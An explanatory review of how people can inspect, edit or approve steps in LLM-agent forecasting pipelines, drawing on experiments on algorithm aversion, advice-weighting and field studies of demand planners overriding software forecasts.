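# Human oversight of forecasting pipelines run by LLM agents

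## Where a person can step into a forecasting pipeline

A forecasting pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns a question about the future, such as how much electricity a city will use tomorrow, into numbers that somebody can act on. Analysts used to do most of these steps by hand, using software for the calculations. Developers now build systems in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, reads the request, writes code to clean the data, picks a forecasting method and reports the result. A model that chooses and carries out actions over several steps like this is called an LLM agent.

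Some of these systems keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person can inspect, change, confirm or stop steps while the system works. An intervention point is a step at which the person's input can change what happens next. Intervention points can improve forecasts because people often know things that no dataset contains. However, *CastClaw* (2026), which presents a forecasting agent with a human in the loop, warns that poorly calibrated corrections can reduce accuracy.

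### One day of electricity demand

Suppose a city utility needs a forecast every afternoon of demand for each hour of the next day. Its forecasting pipeline follows the usual steps, most of which *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists in its survey of such systems.

The agent first turns a plain-language request into settings for the quantity, the area, the number of hours ahead and the deadline. A person can step in here because they know what the forecast is for. For example, a utility that pays heavily for a shortage and little for a surplus wants a forecast somewhat above the middle estimate, which the agent can't learn from the meter readings.

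The agent next cleans the data by scanning the readings for gaps and odd values and writing code to fill or delete them. If last Tuesday evening shows three hours of zeros, an engineer may remember whether a meter broke or there was a blackout. The zeros look the same in both cases but need different treatment.

The agent then chooses candidate models and inputs such as temperature and public holidays. Here a person might know that a large factory moved to night shifts a month ago, so data from before the move no longer reflect current conditions in the city.

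The agent chooses among the candidates by running a historical validation, in which it forecasts past days whose outcomes are known and measures the errors. A model can look better than it is in this test if an input contains information that nobody had at the time of the forecast, a problem that Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call feature leakage in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. This happens, for example, if the test uses recorded temperatures but the real job will have only a weather forecast. A person who knows when each data feed arrives can catch this.

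The winning model now produces the baseline forecast, a set of 24 numbers. A person can add little at this stage, apart from asking for a second model. They can contribute more during the adjustment step, when they or the agent revise the baseline to account for information the model didn't have, such as a stadium concert or a steelworks that will close tomorrow for repairs.

In the last step, the agent delivers the forecast in a report or directly to the software that buys power. A person can still withhold it. This check matters more as agents get more permissions because, as Xu and colleagues point out, broad access to tools can turn a forecasting error into an unnecessary order or alert.

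### What the language model does, and what it leaves to other models

In most such systems, the language model does not calculate the 24 numbers itself. *TimeCopilot* (Garza and Rosillo, 2025) describes an open-source system with the usual division of labour. Its agent first computes diagnostics of the series, such as trend and seasonality. It then proposes candidate models and tests them by cross-validation (repeated tests on different stretches of past data). It starts with simple statistical models and moves to more complex ones only if the simple ones do not perform well enough. Finally, it selects the best model by its error scores, generates the forecast and explains the result in words.

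A separate component, the TimeCopilot Forecaster, runs the models. They range from SeasonalNaive, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, to time series foundation models, large networks that are trained on many collections of series and can forecast a new one without further training. The user can ask the agent about the forecast and the reasoning behind each decision, or bypass the agent and pick models directly. The three-step workflow has no stage where the agent waits for a person's approval.

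Garza and Rosillo evaluated TimeCopilot on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 24 datasets and more than 144,000 series. It had the best overall performance among publicly reproducible entries, at a computing cost of about $24. The entry took the median of three foundation models' forecasts, so the result is evidence for that combination of numerical models. The evaluation did not test whether the language model chooses well, and no user took part.

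The reason for this division of labour is that, according to Xu and colleagues, current evidence does not establish that LLMs extrapolate numbers more accurately than specialised forecasting models. They cite one experiment in which removing the LLM from several forecasters left accuracy unchanged or improved it, and a larger re-evaluation in which the LLM did improve forecasts. The two used different protocols, and the question remains open. Xu and colleagues consider working with written evidence, events and tools a more plausible role for LLMs.

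If a person types "the steelworks is closed tomorrow", the language model receives the sentence, but SeasonalNaive has no input for it. The news can affect the forecast only if the agent uses it to add an input column, choose a different model, or subtract an amount from the final numbers.

### Four kinds of intervention

A person can supply information and let the agent decide how to use it, as with the steelworks. They can change a setting, such as by excluding last Tuesday's data, forcing a particular model or moving the deadline. They can edit the output, as company planners do when they override a statistical sales forecast. They can also approve the work or stop it.

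A person can supply information, change a setting, edit the forecast, or approve it, and each of these can fail in a different way. Information may have no effect, since LLM forecasters often underuse the written context they receive, according to Xu and colleagues. A setting takes effect exactly as entered, but few people can foresee what excluding one day will do to 24 forecast values. An edit is exact and visible, but it skips the historical validation that the model had to pass, unless the system tests the edit separately. Approval adds no knowledge to the forecast and protects against an error only if the person notices it.

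The timing of an intervention matters as much as its kind, because each step uses the previous step's output. In the example of the zeros, suppose that true demand at 6 pm on the last four Tuesdays was close to 500 megawatts (MW), but the readings are 510, 490, 500 and, because of the broken meter, 0. A simple model that averages them forecasts 375 instead of 500. Validation may then favor the bad forecast. If the test day is the Tuesday with the fault, 375 is closer to the recorded zero than 500 is, so it gets the better score. An operator who notices the odd forecast at the end and changes it to 500 corrects only one hour of one day, because the faulty reading stays in the data and next week's forecast will use it again.

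Chen and colleagues make the general point that errors in early stages can invalidate later conclusions, and they recommend that systems record the output of each stage to keep hidden errors from carrying into the next. Human errors can carry forward in the same way. If an engineer mistakes a real fall in demand for a meter fault and has the agent delete those readings, every later step lacks the evidence, including the validation that might have exposed the mistake.

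### How common human involvement is

Neither of the two large surveys from 2026 reports how many systems let a person step in. Chen and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2026 and analysed 47 systems in which an LLM makes at least one decision that changes a multi-step workflow. Eight of these are forecasting systems. The survey classifies every system by architecture, tools and memory but not by human involvement, so the share that involve people can't be calculated from it. Most of the human involvement it describes is in systems built for tasks other than forecasting. Users of LLM-TSFD, which diagnoses industrial faults, say how they want data labelled or cleaned, and the system writes code and refines it through feedback. FinArena, a trading system, takes the user's appetite for risk as an input. Open-TI converts people's descriptions of traffic policies into signal settings.

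By the survey's classification, seven of the eight forecasters keep evidence logs, which store data such as intermediate predictions, tool outputs and validation results. A person can use a log to find out afterwards where a forecast went wrong, but whether they can then change anything depends on the rest of the system.

Other work from 2026 also suggests that human involvement is an occasional design choice for now, though any exact share would be a guess. *CastWorld* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous forecasting, gives agents 49 core tools and lets them request checks, return to an earlier forecast and choose which version to submit, so the agent gives the final approval. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose making human input part of the forecasting loop instead of an external correction, and they list this among future opportunities. Xu and colleagues write that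 human-agent collaboration "needs direct tests". Exceptions include CastClaw and a five-agent electricity load forecaster that takes instructions at every stage.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person accepts, changes or ignores the output. An operator who distrusts the agent may still accept all 24 numbers because the deadline is ten minutes away, so a study that measures only one can mislead about the other.

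Calibrated trust is high when the output is right and low when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting output the person should have corrected, like the 375 MW above. Under-reliance means rejecting or changing output the person should have kept, for instance by cutting a sound forecast of 500 because last week felt quiet.

Garza and Rosillo call transparency about the agent's reasoning critical for trust. They may be right, but an explanation that raises trust in every forecast doesn't help people judge which forecasts to trust. Xu and colleagues warn that fluent explanations can mask poor calibration, and that the confidence an LLM expresses in words is not a reliable guide to its accuracy. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of work that combines human and machine forecasts, lists trust calibration among the field's significant gaps.

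### Measuring whether a correction helped

Accuracy needs a measure, and the choice of measure can decide whether a person's correction counts as an improvement. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

Here yᵢ is the true value in hour i, ŷᵢ is the forecast and n is the number of hours. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the true value before averaging. The mean squared error (MSE) squares each error, so large errors count more. Lower values are better for all three measures.

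The hourly data below are made up. They show how much electricity a sunny city draws from the grid. Rooftop solar panels push that demand close to zero at midday. An operator has edited the agent's forecast, which is now exactly right at 1 pm and less accurate at other hours.

| Hour | True demand (MW) | Agent's forecast | Miss | Edited forecast | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 am | 500 | 520 | 20 (4%) | 535 | 35 (7%) |
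| 10 am | 400 | 380 | 20 (5%) | 365 | 35 (8.75%) |
| 1 pm | 10 | 30 | 20 (200%) | 10 | 0 (0%) |
| Average | | | MAE 20, MAPE 69.7% | | MAE 23.3, MAPE 5.25% |

The agent missed by 20 MW every time, but its MAPE is close to 70%, almost all of it from 1 pm, when true demand was tiny. If true demand at that hour had been 100 MW and the forecast 120 MW, MAPE would have been 9.7%. If true demand had been zero, MAPE would have been undefined, because the calculation divides by the true value. The operator's edits cut MAPE to about a thirteenth but make the forecast worse by MAE. They also raise MSE from 400 to about 817.

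A forecast that states a probability needs a different score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions in a test. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the agent gives a 0.7 chance that demand will pass 600 MW at some point tomorrow. This question scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if demand passes 600 MW and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 each time. One bad score is little evidence about the forecaster, since even with perfect calibration about three in ten events with a forecast of 0.7 will fail to occur. For the same reason, a single outcome is seldom enough to judge whether an operator relied on the agent too much or too little.

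### Person alone, model alone, and both together

A fair test of human involvement needs to compare the forecasts of the person alone, the agent alone, and the two together, over the same hours and by the same measure. Suppose a utility's operator has a mean absolute error of 30 alone, the agent has 20 alone, and the two together have 24. A study that compares only the operator's error with and without the agent will correctly report that the agent helps the operator, but it won't show that the utility would have done better to use the agent's forecast unchanged.

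In a pipeline with an LLM, "model alone" can mean either the whole pipeline without the person or the numerical model without the LLM. Xu and colleagues ask for comparisons with strong numerical models because a model that needs little compute may match the agent. If it does, a person who improves on the agent may only be correcting errors that the LLM introduced.

How hard it is to compare the forecasts with and without an intervention depends on the kind of intervention. When an operator edits the final numbers, the baseline forecast already exists, so anyone who has stored it can score both versions once the day is over. If an engineer instead deletes a day of data at the cleaning stage, every later step changes, and somebody has to run the pipeline a second time without the deletion to get a baseline.

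## Experiments on letting people change a model's forecast

Years before LLM agents existed, psychologists and management researchers tested what happens when people edit a model's final forecasts. The models were ordinary statistical formulas, but participants had much the same choice as an operator at the end of a pipeline, who can keep a forecast, change it or ignore it.

### The test-score experiments

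In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tried to solve a problem they had described a year earlier. In the earlier work, most people who knew nothing about an algorithm's record chose to rely on its forecasts, but people who had watched it make mistakes were much more likely to choose human forecasts, even when they had also seen the human make larger mistakes. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. This kind of under-reliance could affect almost any forecasting model, since every model is sometimes wrong.

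The next experiments tested whether people would accept an imperfect model more readily if they could change its forecasts. In the first, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. A student at the 70th percentile did better than about 70% of test takers. Participants could also use a statistical model. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the model drew on data from thousands of students, used only the same nine facts about each student, and missed by 17.5 percentiles on average.

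Anyone whose forecasts missed by 5 percentiles or less on average earned a $5 bonus. The bonus fell by $1 for every further 5 percentiles, so people with an average miss of 17.5 percentiles got $2 and those above 25 got nothing.

One group had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own. Two other groups had a similar choice, but could change the model's forecasts if they picked it. One of these groups could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and the other could replace any 10 of the 20 forecasts. A fourth group did not have to choose. They saw every forecast from the model and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

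Of the people who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could replace ten forecasts. All three groups that could make changes had smaller average errors and earned more than the group that couldn't. The no-change group did worse because more of its members turned the model down, not because they were worse at forecasting.

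The people with full freedom changed the model's forecasts by about 8 percentiles on average, while forecasts that people made without seeing the model's number differed from it by nearly 19. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people who see a model's forecast before forming an opinion anchor on it, meaning that they stay close to that number. This protected participants from very large errors, and nobody in the free group missed by more than 28 percentiles on average. But anchoring on a bad number would make large errors more likely, and could pull an operator towards the 375 MW that the broken meter produced.

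A second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, tested how much freedom people need. The task was the same, with a maximum bonus of $0.50. The researchers varied how much people who chose the model could change each forecast.

| Largest change allowed (percentiles) | Share choosing the model | Average change made (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 71% | 2.61 |
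| 10 | 71% | 5.00 |

The three groups that could change the model's forecasts did not differ significantly in how often they chose the model. People also changed the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, even when the limit was only 2 percentiles.

### Why a small allowance has a large effect

One explanation is that people dislike committing themselves to mistakes. They know the model will get some forecasts wrong, but they can hope to forecast correctly for every student themselves. If they are allowed to change the model's forecasts, they can step in when one looks wrong.

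This can't be the whole explanation, because a change of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average miss of 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but care much less about how much they have. They tested only limits between 2 and 10 percentiles, so a limit of 1 might attract fewer people and a limit of 20 more.

Letting people adjust forecasts also makes them more willing to use another person's forecasts. In a further experiment, the researchers offered some participants the model's forecasts and others another person's. Permission to change each forecast by up to 5 percentiles raised use of the model's forecasts from 46% to 69% and use of the other person's from 21% to 41%. Some of what looks like distrust of machines may therefore be a general reluctance to hand over a decision.

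### Whether the changes improve the forecast

These experiments don't show that people's changes improve the forecasts. Permission to edit can improve accuracy by getting more people to use a better model, even if the edits themselves make its forecasts less accurate.

The third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues makes it possible to separate the two effects. In it, 818 online participants each made two rounds of 10 forecasts. In the first round, everyone had to work from the model's forecasts. Half the participants had to use them unchanged, a quarter could change each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely.

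The researchers assigned these methods at random, so differences in first-round accuracy show the effect of the edits. The unchanged model had the lowest average error. Forecasts that people could change freely were significantly less accurate. Forecasts with a limit of 10 were slightly less accurate than the unchanged model, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Both groups that could change the model's forecasts rated their satisfaction with their method higher on a five-point scale than the group that couldn't, and the limit on changes made no difference to satisfaction. The groups that could make changes were only slightly more confident that their method had performed well, and the difference was not statistically significant.

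The participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for the second round. More than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some form. Of the people who had been able to edit its forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use the model without any changes, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to edit. Editing a model's forecasts for a while may make people more willing to use them unchanged. However, the no-change group had made no forecasts of their own and so had received no feedback on how they compared with the model, which Dietvorst and colleagues note may explain part of the difference.

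In the second round, people who made limited changes to the model's forecasts missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, and those who used the unchanged model missed by 18.2, a difference that could again be due to chance. The average miss was 20.3 for people who made free changes and 24.5 for those who relied on their own forecasts. Participants chose these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But participants were randomly assigned the option of making either limited or free changes, and those with the limited option did better overall.

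A rough calculation shows how harmful edits can go together with a better result. If 32% of people use the unchanged model and 68% use their own forecasts, the errors from the second round give an average miss of

0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5 = 22.5

Now suppose that permission to edit raises the share using the model to 76%, as in the laboratory, and that the edits worsen the model's average miss from 18.2 to 20:

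0.76 × 20 + 0.24 × 24.5 = 21.1

The average miss fell even though the edits only made the forecasts worse. The average miss would have been 18.2 if everyone had used the model unchanged. These figures combine different groups of people, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its size.

Whether edits like these help an organisation depends on whether its staff can refuse to use the model. If planners can ignore the software and use a spreadsheet, letting them edit its forecasts may be worth some loss of accuracy to get them to use it. When a utility's pipeline sends forecasts straight to the software that buys power, nobody has to be persuaded to use them, so edits help only if they improve accuracy.

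A limit on edits also limits how much they can worsen or improve a forecast. If a person can move the forecast by at most 10, its error can grow or shrink by at most 10. That tradeoff was good in the test-score task, where the model already used every fact that participants had. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that a tight limit may not help when forecasters have important information that the model lacks. For example, if an operator knows that the steelworks will close tomorrow and reduce demand by 80 MW, being allowed to subtract only 10 MW is of little use.

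### Replications and conflicting results

In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) repeated the main comparison with 157 students at a German university. The students forecast the price of a made-up share over ten periods. Four known factors and a random component determined the price, and a "forecasting computer" made the best possible use of the known factors. Students earned €4 for taking part and up to €1.20 for each forecast, depending on its accuracy. The researchers told them that the computer's forecasts had earned at least €0.60 in seven cases out of ten.

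When the students could not change the computer's forecasts, 44% chose the computer. When they could move each forecast by up to €5, on a share worth about €100, 69% chose it. The difference was statistically significant, so the study replicated the original result with a different task in a different country.

Students changed the computer's forecasts by only €2.11 on average. The computer's average error was €13.40 without edits and €13.52 with them. Students who relied on their own forecasts had an average error of €18.28. As in the American experiments, accuracy improved because more people used the computer's forecasts.

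Gubaydullina and colleagues also tested a kind of control closer to changing a setting in a pipeline. A third group of students could not change the forecasts, but if they chose the computer, they could decide how much weight it gave to one of the four factors, the mood of investors. In this group 58% chose the computer, compared with 44% in the no-change group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over the result, and that influence over the inputs is not enough.

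Their data are too limited to support that conclusion. Each group had only 52 or 53 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The share who chose the computer with control over an input (31 of 53) also did not differ significantly from the share with control over the output (36 of 52). The researchers' chi-square test, applied to these figures, gives a p-value of about 0.25, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The researchers note that they had described the adjustable factor as less important than the other three, which may have made control over it seem hardly worth having.

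Older evidence suggests that control at an earlier step can also help. The textbook chapter *Human judgment* describes laboratory experiments in which users of forecasting software were more likely to accept its forecast if they could choose the model from several alternatives. These experiments do not show whether a person who chooses the model or cleans the data in an LLM pipeline will accept the result as readily as one who edits the final numbers.

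Findings on algorithm aversion itself are less consistent. Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, did not replicate the finding that people generally use human advice more than automated advice, but found that after bad advice, people reduced their use of automated advice more sharply than their use of human advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's across a range of estimation and forecasting tasks.

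These results are compatible if the aversion comes mainly from seeing an algorithm fail. Dietvorst and colleagues had also found that most people chose the algorithm before they knew anything about its performance. Aversion is most likely in an operator who compares yesterday's forecast with yesterday's demand every morning. It is less clear whether professionals react the same way, because the participants in the editing experiments were students, other laboratory volunteers and online workers. Dietvorst and colleagues say that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

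### Averaging with a constant weight

Participants in the test-score task had no facts that the model lacked. In many real jobs people do have such facts, at least some of the time, and a good edit depends on recognising when. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend to miss this distinction. Their hypothesis is that people average the algorithm's forecast with their own and use much the same weight every time, whether or not they have valuable private information, meaning information that the algorithm can't access. They call this naïve advice-weighting:

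final = w × algorithm + (1 − w) × own

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the algorithm's forecast. Suppose a shop's planner always uses w = 0.5, and the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 for each of two products.

The planner knows that a local event will raise demand for the first product and forecasts 140. Customers buy 140, but the planner's final forecast is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 140 = 120, which is 20 too low.

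For the second product, the planner has no extra information but forecasts 120 anyway. Customers buy 100. The final forecast is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 120 = 110, which is 10 too high.

The planner used the algorithm the same way for both products, but relied on it too much for the first and too little for the second. This makes it hard to diagnose over-reliance or under-reliance from an average. If the planner moves each forecast halfway towards their own view, the record looks balanced even though both forecasts have avoidable errors.

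Only a planner who changes the weight from product to product can get both kinds right, because no constant weight removes both misses. If w is the weight on the algorithm, the miss is 40w for the first product and 20(1 − w) for the second. Putting all the weight on the algorithm removes the second miss but raises the first to 40, and putting it all on the planner removes the first but raises the second to 20. The best constant weight also depends on how often the planner has special knowledge. If one product in ten is like the first and the rest are like the second, following the algorithm every time gives an average miss of 4, while splitting the difference every time gives 11.

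*Human judgment* notes that a simple average of two forecasts can be more accurate than either. If the algorithm forecasts 110, the planner forecasts 90 and the truth is 100, the errors cancel out and the average is exactly right. But averaging becomes a problem when the planner's forecast gets as much weight on a day when it contains nothing new as on a day when it contains the most important fact.

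Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. As hypothesized, participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by between a fifth and three fifths.

Overconfidence could be one reason people give their own forecasts too much weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people in a fact-checking experiment responded too little to an AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was and, to a lesser extent, because they had too little confidence in the AI. If this also holds for forecasting, operators need to learn how accurate they are themselves, as well as how accurate the model is.

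People can also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information, receives an AI recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly. In this model, the benefit of the AI depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. The title also refers to correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they overlap. For example, a planner who has studied last month's sales may feel more confident when the algorithm agrees, even though it used the same figures.

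### Helping people use what they know

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to tell people which inputs the algorithm used, without explaining how it turned them into a forecast. This cut prediction error by about a quarter. A list of inputs lets a planner check whether the forecast already accounts for a piece of news. If the inputs include the weather, for instance, a hot weekend is no reason to raise the forecast of ice cream sales, but a street festival may be.

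The second remedy was to steer people away from averaging altogether and have them use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. It did better and cut prediction error by about a third. As a formula, the method is

final = algorithm + effect of the private information

In the example, the planner starts from 100 for both products, then adds 40 to the first for the event and nothing to the second. Both forecasts are then exactly right. The planner's general impression that sales will be 120 is no longer part of the calculation.

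The method depends on the planner judging the size of the effect correctly. Suppose the model forecasts 100 and the event adds only 15, so the actual value is 115. A planner who adds 40 misses by 25, while one who averages 100 and 140 misses by only 5. Averaging reduces the error when the planner exaggerates the effect, but it makes the forecast worse when the planner's estimate is accurate.

People can report an event without having to estimate its effect on the forecast. *Human judgment* describes a method for this called human-guided learning, which Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen published in 2023. Forecasters mark the periods in which a special event such as a promotion takes place, but they can't change the forecast directly. An algorithm estimates the event's effect and adjusts the forecast. According to the chapter, this works surprisingly well in large-scale retail. It probably couldn't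 work for an event with no precedent, since the algorithm would have no data from which to estimate the effect. An LLM agent that is told "the steelworks is closed tomorrow" could use the same method if the pipeline has records of earlier closures.

It is also possible to correct people's forecasts afterwards. In a procedure known as Theil's correction, which the same chapter explains, an analyst fits a straight line to a forecaster's past record:

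demand = a₀ + a₁ × forecast + error

The analyst then applies the fitted line to each new forecast. If a planner's forecasts have always been 20 too high, the fit gives a₀ = −20 and a₁ = 1, and the correction turns 120 into 100. Some evidence suggests that this correction improves human forecasts. But it would also turn a well-informed forecast of 140 into 120, because it applies one rule to every forecast, just as a constant weight does. Forecasters who know about the correction may also start to compensate for it.

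A company could instead restrict which forecasts people can change. Field records from four companies suggest that small changes tend to reduce accuracy and large ones to increase it, perhaps because people make large changes when they have important new information. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a field experiment in retail in which human intervention improved machine-learning forecasts most when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and was least likely to help when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high.

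That seems to conflict with what Agarwal and colleagues recommend for fact-checking: automating the cases where the AI is confident and giving people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. They found that once the AI handles the confident cases alone, showing people its predictions for the uncertain cases adds almost nothing.

The two results may differ because the uncertainty has different causes. A fact-checker can sometimes settle a claim that an AI rates as uncertain, because the answer already exists. Next week's sales of an erratic product may be unpredictable for everyone, and a person who edits that forecast is likely to add their own error to the model's. A wide range in the forecast for tomorrow's 6 pm demand is therefore not enough reason to ask an operator to correct it. It helps to check whether the range is wide because the model lacks specific information, such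 as whether a stadium concert will go ahead.

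## Planners who override forecasts in companies

Demand planners estimate how much of each product customers will buy, so that their company can make or order the right amount. Most of them start from a software forecast and change it when they think they know better. Studies of their records provide the largest body of evidence on how people correct forecasts at work. The software in these studies used statistical or machine-learning models rather than LLM agents, so the results don't show how planners would treat an agent that also gives reasons for its numbers.

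### Four companies and 66,000 forecasts

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at a pharmaceutical manufacturer, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. In three of the four companies, planners' changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate, and lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it.

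An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), describes the process and gives detailed figures, which may differ slightly from the published ones. Every month, or every week at the retailer, the software produced forecasts with simple methods such as exponential smoothing, which gives recent sales more weight than older ones. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then discussed these forecasts, along with promotion plans, weather forecasts and stock levels, and agreed on a final forecast. For 1,536 products, the researchers compared the software's forecast for the next period, the final forecast and what customers bought.

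The food company changed 92% of its forecasts, the pharmaceutical company 63% and the cleaning-products company 61%. The retailer changed only 8% in one product group and 14% in another, perhaps because its four forecasters had to make more than 26,000 forecasts a week. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the pharmaceutical company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took up about 80 hours of managers' time.

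The table shows the errors before and after planners changed a forecast. The averages leave out the most extreme 2% of values.

| Change | Number of forecasts | MAPE before | MAPE after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
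| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast reduced both the average and the median error at the manufacturers and the retailer. When the manufacturers raised a forecast, the median error fell but the average error rose. Most of the added error must therefore have come from a minority of increases that were far too large or should have been cuts.

### Why increases do worse than cuts

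A planner's change makes a forecast worse if it goes in the wrong direction or overshoots actual sales by more than the original forecast missed them. A change in the right direction still helps if it is too small or somewhat too large. Suppose the software forecasts 100 and customers buy 120. Raising the forecast to 110 or 135 improves it, but raising it to 150 makes it worse.

At the manufacturers, about a third of planners' increases to forecasts were too small, a third too large and a third in the wrong direction, while 28% of their cuts were in the wrong direction. The retailer's planners chose the wrong direction for 51% of their increases and 21% of their cuts.

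Fildes and colleagues attribute this pattern to optimism, since planners may expect too much from a promotion that marketing staff are enthusiastic about. The researchers also considered whether planners had foreseen real effects but expected them too early. If so, few of the changes made just after a wrong-direction change should also have been wrong, but at the manufacturers 33% were.

MAPE exaggerates the advantage of cutting forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100%, but one that is too high can miss by any percentage. Suppose sales are equally likely to be 50 or 150. A forecast of 100 then misses by 100% or 33%, for an average of 67%. Someone who knows nothing about the product can bring that average down to 50% by lowering the forecast to 75, even though the average miss is still 50 units. The counts of changes in the wrong direction don't have this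 problem, and they also favour cuts.

### Why large changes do better than small ones

The researchers split the changes at the median size for each company and direction. Among the manufacturers' increases, 74% of the larger ones were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. For cuts, the figures were 79% and 63%. The retailer's larger changes were also in the right direction more often, though the difference was small for cuts.

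Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners want a good reason before making a large change to a forecast, because senior managers may notice if it goes wrong. Small changes are more often a way to hedge or to show that the planner has done some work. People also easily find explanations for random movements in a sales graph, which can make them overconfident that a change will help.

The researchers couldn't observe the quality of the information behind a change, and the size of the change is only a rough clue to it. If a company accepted only changes of more than 20%, its planners might start turning 10% changes into 25% ones, and large changes would no longer be a sign of good information.

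### What the planners were correcting

Some corrections looked useful because the software's forecast was poor. The researchers also calculated a naive forecast, which repeats the last period's sales. For the forecasts that the retailer's planners lowered, the mean absolute percentage error was 40.9% for the software, 28.5% for the planners and 24.5% for the naive forecast. The planners improved on the software, but the retailer might have done better still by repeating last week's sales. It couldn't have done this exactly, because the companies had only provisional figures for the latest period when they forecast.

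The manufacturers' cuts do better in this comparison. They lowered the MAPE to 26.6%, compared with 41.4% for the naive forecast. In these cases, the planners seem to have had information that neither the software nor the latest sales figure contained.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. As in earlier research, increases were more likely to do harm than cuts. Cuts typically helped, especially large ones.

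More advanced software doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) used about 30 million retail forecasts to study how planners changed AI-generated demand forecasts. The changes did not improve accuracy on average. Large cuts were generally accurate but rare. Planners made large increases more frequently, and these were often wrong.

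These records come from ordinary work, in which planners chose which forecasts to change. Comparing forecasts before and after a change is still fair, but the difference between large and small changes doesn't show what would happen if a planner made a small change larger, because planners had different reasons for each.

### People at two steps or at all six

Revilla and colleagues ran a field experiment that let people intervene at several steps of a forecasting pipeline. A multinational supplier of consumer goods used machine learning to forecast demand from one of China's largest online retailers. The pipeline had six steps, including two main ones. In one, the system estimated how demand would divide between regions. In the other, it set the relative weights of the supplier's own forecast and the retailer's.

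The researchers randomly assigned 1,888 products to three arrangements for 50 weeks. The system handled 873 products alone. Forecasters could intervene at the two main steps for 746 products and at all six steps for 269. The last group was smaller to limit the forecasters' workload. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years of experience and could check stock levels, promotions and changes in marketing plans with other departments.

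The table gives the estimated average error as a share of true demand, so 0.50 means the forecast missed by half. Products count as new for the first six months after launch.

| Products and forecast horizon | System alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
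| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

Letting people intervene at all six steps halved the error of 13-week forecasts for established products, but more than doubled the error for new products at both two and 13 weeks. Two-week forecasts for established products were best when people could intervene at two steps, and intervention at all six gave no detectable improvement over the system alone. Adding intervention points therefore doesn't steadily improve or worsen a forecast.

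Revilla and colleagues attribute the results to uncertainty. Forecasters know how promotions and product life cycles usually affect an established product, but when a product has little sales history, they may mistake random movements for patterns. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, and one result fits it poorly. The researchers treat established products as less uncertain, but the system working alone had a larger 13-week error for them than for new products.

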